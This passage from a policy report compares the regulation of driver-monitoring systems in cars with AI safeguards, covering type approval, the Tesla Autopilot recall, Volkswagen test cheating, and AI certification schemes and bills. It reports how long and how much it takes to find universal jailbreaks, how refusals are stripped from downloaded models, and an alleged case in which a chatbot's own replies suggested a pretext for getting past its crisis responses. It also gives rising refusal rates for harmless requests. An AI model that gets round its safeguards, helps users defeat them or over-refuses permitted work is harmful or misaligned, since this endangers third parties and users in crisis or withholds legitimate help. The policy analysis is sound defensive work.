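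Some of the largest differences are in cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same help as attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, the stricter one for general use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the effect of a similar arrangement, Daybreak Blue, which gives vetted defenders looser settings.

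| Task | Completed with standard access | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to prove that a vulnerability is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks for testing | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Daybreak Blue, GPT-6 Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, and OpenAI keeps monitoring. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security, because anyone who stole a trusted account would get its looser settings.

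OpenAI can also tighten the settings by giving accounts it considers risky a version that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses. A distraction warning can't be stricter with drivers who have a bad record, because the EU rule bans it from identifying them.

### Rewording, dismissing and lying about age

The drivers in IIHS's Tesla study learned to nudge the steering wheel, and chatbot users learn which wordings get an answer. Much of this rewording is harmless. If a filter blocks a chemistry student's question about a pesticide, the student can correct the mistake by explaining that the question is for coursework. But a poisoner can give the same explanation, and the filter can't check whether it's true.

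Rewording is more worrying when the safeguard is meant to protect the user. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, Adam Raine's parents allege that he got past ChatGPT's crisis responses by giving a harmless reason for his questions, and that the chatbot's replies had suggested this reason. A crisis detector should therefore not let an innocent explanation cancel earlier signs of danger. OpenAI now tests its models on conversations in which no single message reveals the risk, and reports that GPT-6 Astra handles them significantly better than earlier models.

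Reminders are even easier to get past, because users can dismiss them unread. Operators could vary the wording or briefly pause the conversation, but this would annoy users more. If the reminder timer covers only one conversation, users can reset it by starting another. A timer for the whole account would fix that, but it wouldn't count time spent on a second account or another company's chatbot.

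A child can also get around an age limit by typing a false date of birth. OpenAI's age prediction makes this less effective, but children can still borrow a parent's account, and the prediction will then be based partly on the parent's conversations.

### How much work a jailbreak takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts attack AI products to test their safeguards. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found one in every system they tried. These jailbreaks extracted forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

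Getting around the safeguards took much more effort than before, though. In two tests of protections against biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to get past those on the first system and over 7 hours for those on the second, released six months later.

In 2026, AISI took about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

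FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, measures how hard it is to get around a model's safeguards by how much money an attacker would have to spend. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

| Model, July 2026 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
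|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The costs are based on an attacker with little skill who relies on FAR.AI's tools. An expert would find more jailbreaks, for some models about ten times as many. FAR.AI also tested only some of the known kinds of attack, so the two strongest models may have weaknesses it did not look for.

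AI laboratories' own tests also show progress. OpenAI tried the same set of jailbreak prompts on successive models, without the extra filters it uses in its products.

| Type of request | Refused by GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI's attack programs wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. Half the prompts came from a program that OpenAI had not used to train GPT-6 Astra, however, so the model had not simply memorised that program's attacks. Four outside firms also failed to find a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company added protections against them.

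A refusal rate of 98.2 per cent also protects less than it seems to against someone who keeps trying. If each new prompt had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. In practice, the extra filters would stop some of those answers, and OpenAI might ban the account first. OpenAI argues that a would-be weapon-maker would need repeated help with many steps, so one answer would not be enough.

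Some of the added protection also blocked harmless users. In a test by the biosecurity group SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent.

Progress is also uneven across subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's attack team, reported that a biological jailbreak took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI found only a very weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and attributes good protection mainly to companies' effort. Attackers' tools are also improving. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak may become a poor measure of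 security.

### Safeguards removed from downloaded models

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals, and that users can disable separate filters. The developer can't ban these users or fix the copies they already have.

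Developers can instead filter a model's training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked well in protein models and affected little else, but that further training might undo it. A legislature that wants protection against weapons-making to last after people download a model would therefore have to regulate what companies release, because it can't rely on filters after release.

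Open weights are a smaller problem for safeguards that protect the user. A company that builds a companion chatbot on a downloaded model still runs a service, and the law can require that service to have a crisis detector. Few people in distress are likely to set up their own model to avoid the detector.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Each driver who wants to defeat monitoring with a steering-wheel weight has to buy or make one, but a jailbreak is often just text that people can copy for free. If an expert spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. AISI's ten-minute test shows the effect of copying, because its experts only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. FAR.AI reports that some of its attacks used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

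AI companies can at least fix a hosted product quickly. Anthropic had its new filter against the Amazon researchers' technique ready in less than three weeks.

The people who get past a weapons filter are also more dangerous than those it stops. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, 980 give up when it refuses, and the other 20 find a jailbreak. If those 20 include everyone with laboratory training, the filter has stopped 98 per cent of the people but prevented much less than 98 per cent of the danger. The filter would still be useful, because novices may gain the most from a chatbot's help. AISI found that people without a biology background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used AI as well as the internet. It also expects novices to need far longer than experts to develop a jailbreak.

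An attacker who can't break Claude Fable 5 can also try Grok 4.5 for $58, or wait for a downloadable model to catch up. AISI found that two recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Strong safeguards on the most capable models therefore mostly delay attackers, and AISI thinks defenders can use that time to prepare. A safeguard achieves very little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could also produce the one exploit that the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5.

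A driver who defeats a warning mainly endangers people nearby, and only while driving. Someone who gets past an AI system's filter on cyberattack requests might attack hospitals in several countries. Workarounds that are tolerable in cars are therefore unacceptable for some AI safeguards, even if only a few people use them.

The comparison works much better for safeguards that protect ordinary users from their own inattention or distress. Suppose 1,000 users are in crisis and 50 of them deliberately avoid detection. If the detector identifies 90 per cent of the others, 855 people still see a helpline. The 50 also need help, but their workaround doesn't stop the safeguard from helping other users, just as a driver who tapes over a camera doesn't disable the warning in other cars.

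### Which safeguards can have an off switch

Whether users should be able to switch off a safeguard depends mainly on who is harmed when they do. Adults who use a break reminder are the ones annoyed by its false alarms and the ones harmed if they miss a useful reminder, so they can decide which matters more. A weapons filter's false alarms also annoy its users, but misuse harms strangers, so even well-meaning users would turn the filter off too often.

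Some users, such as children and adults in a crisis, can't judge their own interests well. The state of mind that makes a crisis detector useful to someone may also make them want to turn it off.

| Safeguard | Mainly protects | Defensible off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder, adult | User | Yes |
| Break reminder or time limit, child | User | Only for a parent |
| Filter on sexual content | Children who use the product | Yes, for adults |
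| Crisis referral | User | For one conversation, then it returns |
| Block on self-harm instructions | User | No |
| Weapons or cyberattack filter | Others | No, but looser settings for vetted users |
| Mark showing that AI made a picture | Others | No |

A novelist writing a suicide scene needs a way to stop a helpline referral from appearing after every page. The AI could let users switch off the referral for one conversation, much as drivers can switch off the distraction warning until they next start the car. The block on suicide instructions should stay on, because the novelist can write the scene without them and a suicidal user might act on them.

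The distraction warning doesn't fit this principle neatly, since it protects pedestrians but has an off switch. It probably has one because drivers have no other quick remedy for false alarms. When AI filters that protect other people raise false alarms, companies can offer other remedies, such as appeals, an answer from a weaker model or looser settings for professionals.

### Who should answer for a workaround

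AI developers can't reasonably be held liable for every jailbreak, because AISI has found one in every system it has tested. They should be liable for publicly known weaknesses that competitors have already fixed. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard takes this approach, including only defences that other developers already run. The UN rule for partial automation similarly requires carmakers to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

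From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. If it is, the maker can't reduce its liability to the victim because a third party also contributed to the harm. Courts still have to decide when a filter that users can get around counts as a defect.

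The response should also depend on what the workaround allows. Anthropic has published a draft scale that rates cyber jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A regulator could use such a scale to set deadlines for repairs. The regulator would have to check the evidence first, since a claimed jailbreak may not be one. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined one researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5, while the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

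People who sell ways around safeguards are an easier target than those who use them. The American Clean Air Act prohibits people from selling parts whose main effect is to defeat a vehicle's emission controls, if they know or should know that buyers will use them for that. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of entering its AI service with stolen customer credentials, bypassing the filters and reselling access. The stolen credentials strengthened Microsoft's case. Someone who only sells a jailbreak prompt has not broken into anything, so a legislature may need to create a specific offence. The offence should exempt researchers who report weaknesses to the maker, because makers need their help to find them before attackers do.

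Users should be held responsible for the harm they intend, such as an attack on a company's network. Rewording a question should not be an offence in itself, and breaking a company's terms of use is a poor reason to deny protection to someone in crisis. In its November 2025 response to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, and cited terms that forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. This defence is weak when a safeguard is meant for suicidal users, because the company should expect some of them to try to bypass it.

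Responsibility is hardest to assign for downloaded models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. Someone who publishes the altered copy may therefore have none of a provider's duties, even though the original developer can no longer control it.

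### The privacy cost of checking users

Looser settings for adults require an age check. In the earlier example of a service with 900 adults and 100 minors, asking everyone for a document would mean collecting the details of all 900 adults. If the service estimated ages first, only the 45 adults misclassified as minors would need to prove their age.

Even a small collection of identity documents is a risk. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a contractor and may have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos, which the contractor used to review appeals about age. The European Commission has published a design for an app that tells a website only that a person is above a certain age. This would be enough for an adult mode, and it avoids giving each website a copy of the person's identity document.

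It would not be enough for access to advanced cyber tools, where the company needs to know who the user is and who employs them. Checking this is reasonable for a few thousand professionals who want unusual abilities. If every chatbot user had to identify themselves, some people might stop asking about an illness or a violent partner.

Companies also need to recognise attackers who return under another name or spread a harmful project over several conversations. This requires them to keep and connect records that a car's closed-loop distraction system would delete. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models label each user's requests with a separate identifier, which need not contain a name. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

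Without such information, companies may have to take much broader action. On 12 June 2026, after learning of the Amazon researchers' technique, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

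## How cars are approved and checked after sale

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, it has to satisfy a national authority that the car's driver monitoring works. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator investigates afterwards if it suspects a problem. Under both systems, the authorities learn little about how well the monitoring works on ordinary roads.

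### From the maker's file to the certificate

A carmaker that wants to sell a new model across the EU can apply to the approval authority of any member state and use one of the technical services that authority has designated. For each of the two warnings, the carmaker submits a documentation package that explains how the system works and how it was tested by the carmaker.

The package must describe the driving pattern that sets off the drowsiness warning. For distraction, it must map the three gaze areas onto the hatchback's cabin and mark where the test driver will look.

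The European Commission lets the maker use its own test data from another vehicle instead of the hatchback if it explains how the two are similar or how it adapted the system. This spares makers an expensive study for every model. But these systems detect drowsiness from steering, and a tall van moves differently in its lane from a hatchback, so the technical service has to examine the explanation carefully.

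The technical service also looks for oddities in the drowsiness data, such as an unusual number of outliers. It may ask for the complete raw data from test drives of its choice, including data that the maker excluded. Asking for this data is its best protection against a selective report, but the rule doesn't require it to do so.

If everything is in order, the authority issues the certificate. According to the German carmakers' association VDA, approval in one member state allows a car to be sold throughout the EU. The maker avoids 26 more applications, but if one authority is careless, the cars it wrongly approves can be sold in every other member state too.

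Some of the package stays secret. Makers disclose the list of system inputs only for the approval, and the technical service may not pass the list of secondary inputs on to the authority. Secondary inputs supplement the main signals and, in a drowsiness system, could include a measurement of the driver's body. The authority can therefore sign a certificate without knowing everything the system reacts to. The Commission doesn't explain the secrecy, which presumably protects makers from competitors.

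### What the technical service tests for itself

The two rules differ a great deal in how much they leave to the maker.

| | Drowsiness warning | Distraction warning |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's own study | At least ten drivers, with a pass mark | Repeated tests with human drivers, no pass mark |
| Technical service's own test | One protocol, which the maker proposes | Up to 28 looks, at spots the maker proposes |
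| Result needed | One warning in up to three runs | A warning for every spot, with up to two re-tests |

The distraction test is fairly independent. The technical service measures every look itself, and the authority may decide the order of the spots. The maker still has some influence. It proposes the spots, and the European Commission lets it declare in advance certain behaviours that the system won't treat as distraction during the test.

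For drowsiness, the maker's study provides nearly all the evidence. The technical service's test only has to produce one warning. The rule doesn't specify the form of the test, which might involve a driver imitating a sleepy person's steering. If the system gives no warning, the technical service may try twice more. A system that reacted to the imitation only 40 per cent of the time would have a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one warning in three runs. The technical service must analyse the cause of each failed run and may then vary the test, but only within the range that the maker's protocol allows.

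This test shows that the system in the car is working and reacts to something, but it provides almost no evidence of how many sleepy drivers the system would miss. The Commission had a good reason not to demand full independent studies, since each would need a new group of exhausted volunteers. It could still have required the technical service to attend some of the maker's test drives or check the raw data from a few drives chosen at random.

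### Who pays the technical service

The carmaker pays the technical service that examines its car. When the EU reformed type approval in 2018, the Commission proposed ending these direct payments, but the final law left the proposal out, according to legalblog.ie's *Surveillance Vehicles [EU]*.

Technical services have a conflict of interest because they compete for customers, and a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. The drowsiness rule makes this worse by leaving much to the technical service's judgement. A service that accepts the summary instead of asking for raw data makes less work for its customer, and is quicker and probably cheaper.

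The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) relies on supervision instead. The authority that designates a technical service must continuously monitor it. The Commission audits the national authorities, and both the Commission and other member states can challenge a technical service's authorisation. A service that approved plainly defective systems would therefore risk its whole business. Supervision is less likely to catch a service that merely asks few questions, because its reports will look much like those of other services.

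Legislators could remove the incentive by having makers pay a fee to the authority, which would then choose the technical service. The service would no longer depend on the goodwill of the company it was examining. However, makers would lose the convenience of working with a service they know, and the authority would need enough staff to assign the work promptly.

### Stars for doing more than the law requires

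Euro NCAP's star ratings give carmakers a commercial reason to exceed the legal minimum. For the highest ratings, Euro NCAP now expects cars to track the driver's eyes and head continuously and to adjust their assistance systems to the driver's state. Cars earn extra credit if they recognise signs of alcohol or drugs, or can stop safely when the driver no longer responds. Euro NCAP also rewards physical buttons for common functions, which may reduce distraction.

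It has also asked for better evidence about different drivers. The EU spot-check can use a single clean-shaven person without glasses. Euro NCAP's *Driver Status Monitoring* (2022), guidance that applied from January 2023, required makers to show that their systems worked for:

- drivers from their late teens to at least 80
- people ranging from small women to tall men
- all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use
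- drivers with short facial hair, clear glasses or ordinary sunglasses

Some drivers are harder to monitor, such as those with a beard longer than 15 centimetres, a face mask or very dark sunglasses. The car had to tell these drivers if its monitoring worked less well. The EU rule accepts a note in the manual.

Euro NCAP also relies largely on a dossier from the maker, which its laboratories supplement with spot tests, so its results are not fully independent either. And a maker of cheap cars can decide that it doesn't need five stars. But Euro NCAP can raise its requirements every few years without a new law. The legal pass mark for detecting drowsiness appears not to have changed since 2021, so much of the pressure to improve has to come from Euro NCAP's ratings.

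### Checks on cars already on the road

Authorities used to test mainly prototypes before approval. Since the 2018 reform, member states also have to spot-check cars already on the market and publish the results. The minimum is one check a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered, and at least five per country. A country that registers 400,000 new vehicles therefore has to do ten checks a year. These may cover brakes, exhaust gases or any of dozens of other requirements, so years could pass before one covers driver monitoring.

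The drowsiness rule makes such a check easier to arrange because the certificate carries a code that inspectors can use to request the test protocol from the technical service. But a car that the maker tuned to this protocol would pass it again, so inspectors would learn more from a protocol the maker had never seen.

Periodic roadworthiness tests cover far more cars, but in much less depth. The inspector switches the car on and looks at the failure signal. If the system detects a fault during driving that it can't detect at a standstill, it must store the fault and show the signal again at every start. This check catches a broken camera or a loose connection, but a system with no fault would pass even if it missed nearly every sleepy driver, because the inspector doesn't test whether it detects them. EU rules also don't require a first inspection until four years after registration, so some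 cars registered in July 2026 won't be inspected until 2030.

Makers can also change the monitoring after approval through software updates. UN Regulation No 156, which the EU applies to new cars, requires each maker to have an approved process for managing updates. The maker must work out whether an update affects an approved system and, if it does, get the authority's agreement before installing it. An update like the one that made the Triton pickup's monitoring less sensitive would probably need that agreement in the EU. But the maker makes the first judgement, and an authority can't easily review a change that nobody has reported.

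### American self-certification

NHTSA sets performance standards, and American carmakers declare that their vehicles meet them. They don't need a certificate from the government, but the agency investigates when it has doubts.

In the US, doubts about a car's certification can arise after it is already in service, as happened with Tesla's Cybercab. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in these driverless cars in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors, but Tesla had certified that they met every applicable federal standard. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had concluded that the cars complied. In the EU, an authority would have had to decide whether they complied before any of them carried a passenger.

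Self-certification is faster and lets the regulator concentrate on vehicles that cause concern. But the United States has no driver-monitoring standard for carmakers to certify against, so NHTSA can act only if it finds a safety defect, which usually means waiting for crashes.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles with Autopilot on (Fortune (2024)). NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because it had too little data or the other driver was at fault. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

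| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

In these 467 crashes, 54 people were injured and 14 died. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that took over so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on. It based this conclusion on how the crashes happened, especially the 211 in which an attentive driver would have had time to react. The figures don't show whether Autopilot caused more crashes per mile than ordinary driving.

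NHTSA presented its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, every model it had equipped with Autopilot in the United States. Owners didn't have to visit a workshop, because the remedy was a software update. It had five parts:

- larger attention warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models
- stricter attention checks when approaching junctions with traffic controls away from motorways
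- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom Autopilot had repeatedly forced off the system
- an optional setting that makes it more obvious when the driver has switched off the steering by accident

By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 98.8 per cent of the cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a workshop visit come close to that.

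On 25 April 2024, the day NHTSA closed its first investigation, it opened a second into whether the recall update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, and all three types of crash were still occurring.

NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), describes other problems. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's test centre could find no difference in when warnings began under the old and new software. Tesla had already altered the sensitivity of the new checks that follow activation. Owners of existing cars had to turn on the optional setting themselves and could turn it off, even while driving. Tesla had also released other updates to address similar crashes outside the recall.

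Even a very good remedy would leave some crashes among two million cars, so twenty crashes in about four months don't prove that this one failed. To measure its effect, NHTSA needed to know how far people had driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update. Only Tesla had that data, so NHTSA asked it for monthly figures up to the recall date and weekly figures after that.

NHTSA appears not to have reached a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years later. CBT News still listed Autopilot among the agency's open investigations in October 2025. Safety experts told Fortune in 2024 that NHTSA could demand further remedies, limit where Autopilot works or make Tesla disable it until it was fixed, but it has apparently done none of these.

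In January 2026, Tesla stopped including automatic steering as standard on new Model 3s and Model Ys in North America, so buyers who want it have to subscribe to the more advanced Full Self-Driving package (Electrek, 2026). In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded one of the separate investigations into that package and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026).

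A software remedy can be much easier to assess when the fault is mechanical or electrical. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into failing power steering in about 376,000 Teslas, after a remote update and a recall in early 2025 (Quartz, 2026). An engineer can measure whether the steering assistance still cuts out. It is much harder to establish whether new warnings make drivers pay more attention, and the result may change as drivers get used to them.

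The regulator has had doubts about an update from Waymo as well as Tesla's. Waymo's driverless taxis had been passing stopped school buses, and the company finished updating them in November 2025 to fix the problem. NHTSA later found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, and opened an inquiry into why.

The American system does have one advantage over the European driver-monitoring rules. Makers must report certain serious crashes, including fatal ones in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey in August 2026 that police had attributed to the driver losing control. Tesla reported to NHTSA that driver assistance had been engaged. The public version of Tesla's data is redacted, and the report doesn't establish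 that the system caused the crash. Without the reporting duty, though, investigators might never have known to ask whether it did.

The European distraction and drowsiness rules include no such duty. A regulator could combine both approaches by testing the system before sale and then requiring makers to report crashes, distances driven and later software changes. It could then calculate within months whether an update had affected the crash rate, rather than having to request the data after fatal crashes.

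### How the EU's rules became UN rules

Other countries can now adopt the European approach without writing their own rules. In March 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations recommended two new regulations for a vote, No 182 on drowsiness warnings and No 183 on distraction warnings. GlobalAutoRegs records that the distraction regulation, which is based on the EU's, passed by 35 votes to none.

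The EU votes on behalf of its 27 member states at these meetings, so as few as eight of the 35 votes may have come from elsewhere. But a new regulation needs a four-fifths majority, in this case 28 votes, so the EU could not have passed it alone.

Countries that apply a UN regulation accept each other's approvals under it. A Japanese carmaker, for instance, could use one approval both at home and in Europe. Each country still decides whether to make the warning compulsory. The United States and China are not part of this agreement, so they do not have to accept the approvals.

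The EU's advantage was that it already had a complete text, with definitions, time limits and a test that laboratories could run. Governments that want a similar rule can save years by starting from that text, and carmakers would rather build one system than several. India's committee had already borrowed the 40 per cent pass mark for drowsiness.

The drawback is that other countries also inherit compromises the Commission made for its own reasons. It settled on 3.5 seconds partly because it considered the technology immature in 2023, and cameras have presumably improved since. Once many countries share a standard, raising it takes another round of negotiation and another four-fifths majority. A legislature that expects others to copy its rule therefore has an extra reason to include a date for stricter requirements in the original version.

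### Tests that a car can recognise

Type approval has failed badly before. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test. The software detected a test from clues such as steering-wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, including millions that European authorities had approved.

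Researchers at West Virginia University, not official laboratories, found the high emissions by putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Many other makers' diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Some makers had designed their emission controls to work best in a narrow range of conditions that included those of the test, such as mild temperatures.

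A maker of driver monitoring could cheat in the same way. In the distraction spot-check, the driver alternates between looking ahead and staring at one spot after another. Software could recognise this unusual pattern and warn promptly, but give drivers more time on ordinary trips so that fewer of them complain about nuisance alarms. This would be illegal because the time limits also apply on the road, but neither monitoring rule includes a check for it.

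There is no evidence that any carmaker has cheated in this way. Honest tuning is a more likely problem, because engineers who know the 14 zones and have proposed the exact spots will naturally make sure the system works there, and may spend less time on drivers who slouch or look down at a phone beside the seat. For drowsiness, the carmaker itself writes the test that the technical service uses, so it has little reason to cheat.

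The secrecy around system inputs makes both problems harder to detect. An inspector who doesn't know what a system reacts to can't easily tell whether it is responding to the driver or to some feature of the test.

In September 2017, the EU added a test on public roads to its emissions requirements for new types of car. Portable equipment measures the car's emissions on a route with varying speeds and traffic. The test first allowed up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and the EU later tightened this.

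Authorities could check distraction warnings in much the same way. They could buy or rent a few ordinary cars without telling the maker, install their own cameras and let volunteers drive their normal routes with a safety driver beside them. Reviewers would then compare the warnings with the recorded glances. They wouldn't need the maker's software or any data from the car, so neither trade secrets nor the closed loop would prevent the check. Testing drowsiness warnings this way would be slower, because most volunteers would stay awake, but reviewers could use the same drives to count false alarms, which neither approval test requires.

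## Certifying AI safeguards in products that change after release

A carmaker gets a design approved and then builds it for years, but an AI company may change a chatbot's model, instructions or filters every week. A certificate could soon describe a product that no longer exists. No American or EU law requires an outside body to certify a general chatbot's crisis detector before release, but existing schemes contain some of the parts such a certificate would need.

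### Who checks AI safeguards now

| Scheme | Who does the checking | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the provider itself | Starts on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The provider and, in most cases, outside evaluators; the Commission's AI Office receives the reports | Voluntary, but the Commission can enforce the duties behind it since August 2026 |
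| California's SB 53 | The developer, which reports to the state | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| British and American government institutes | The institutes' own testers | Voluntary in form |

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the law. Unlike in type approval, the provider of most such systems, including those that sort job applications or score borrowers, assesses its own product and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, unless the provider has followed harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply. The European Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date.

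Most crisis detectors will fall outside this procedure even after 2027, because the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk only if the system uses biometric data, such as a face or voice. A detector that analyzes typed messages therefore doesn't count as high-risk, though one that detects distress in a user's voice might.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers the models that companies build chatbots on. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models by the time they release it, and update the report when the risks change materially. They must normally use independent evaluators, but a company that has searched for qualified ones and found none is exempt from this requirement.

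California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it does not set a test to pass. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

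The California and New York laws would not cover most failures of a crisis detector. As FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, both states' definitions of catastrophic risk require the deaths, injuries or damage to arise from a single incident. If a chatbot failed hundreds of suicidal users one at a time, those failures would not meet either definition.

Government institutes test some models before release, by agreement with the developer. Roll Call reports that around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the most capable ones. The reviews seem to have become less voluntary since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It also reports that the White House's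 SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

AISI does its own testing, though it depends on companies' cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select.

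### Three American bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in what a developer would have to prove.

| Bill | What the developer must show | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | That its precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level | A licensed independent verification organisation | Continuously, for the largest developers |
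| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | That the model should be approved | The regulator, relying on independent verifiers | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | That the model meets government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Before the company uses or releases the model |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act describes outside checks in the most detail. According to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years and had revenue above $50 million would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. One that had spent $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also have to retain a verifier that could access unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours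 to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. Trahan updated the bill in November, so some of these details may have changed.

The weak point is the standard the verifier would apply. In the July version, precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model because one expected it to lead to more medical discoveries. The drowsiness rule's 40 per cent is a low threshold, but a technical service can at least tell whether a system has reached it.

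Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The government would do the testing, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and incident reporting. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Anthropic took about three months to get from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, so several generations of models could appear before those measures start. Some delay is hard to avoid, though, because someone must first write the standards and hire the evaluators.

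All three bills focus on catastrophic harm. A separate bill that Schiff announced in June comes closer to certifying a crisis detector. It would require chatbot providers to have documented crisis protocols for children, notify parents of imminent danger and undergo an annual independent child-safety audit with a public summary (Office of Adam Schiff (2026)).

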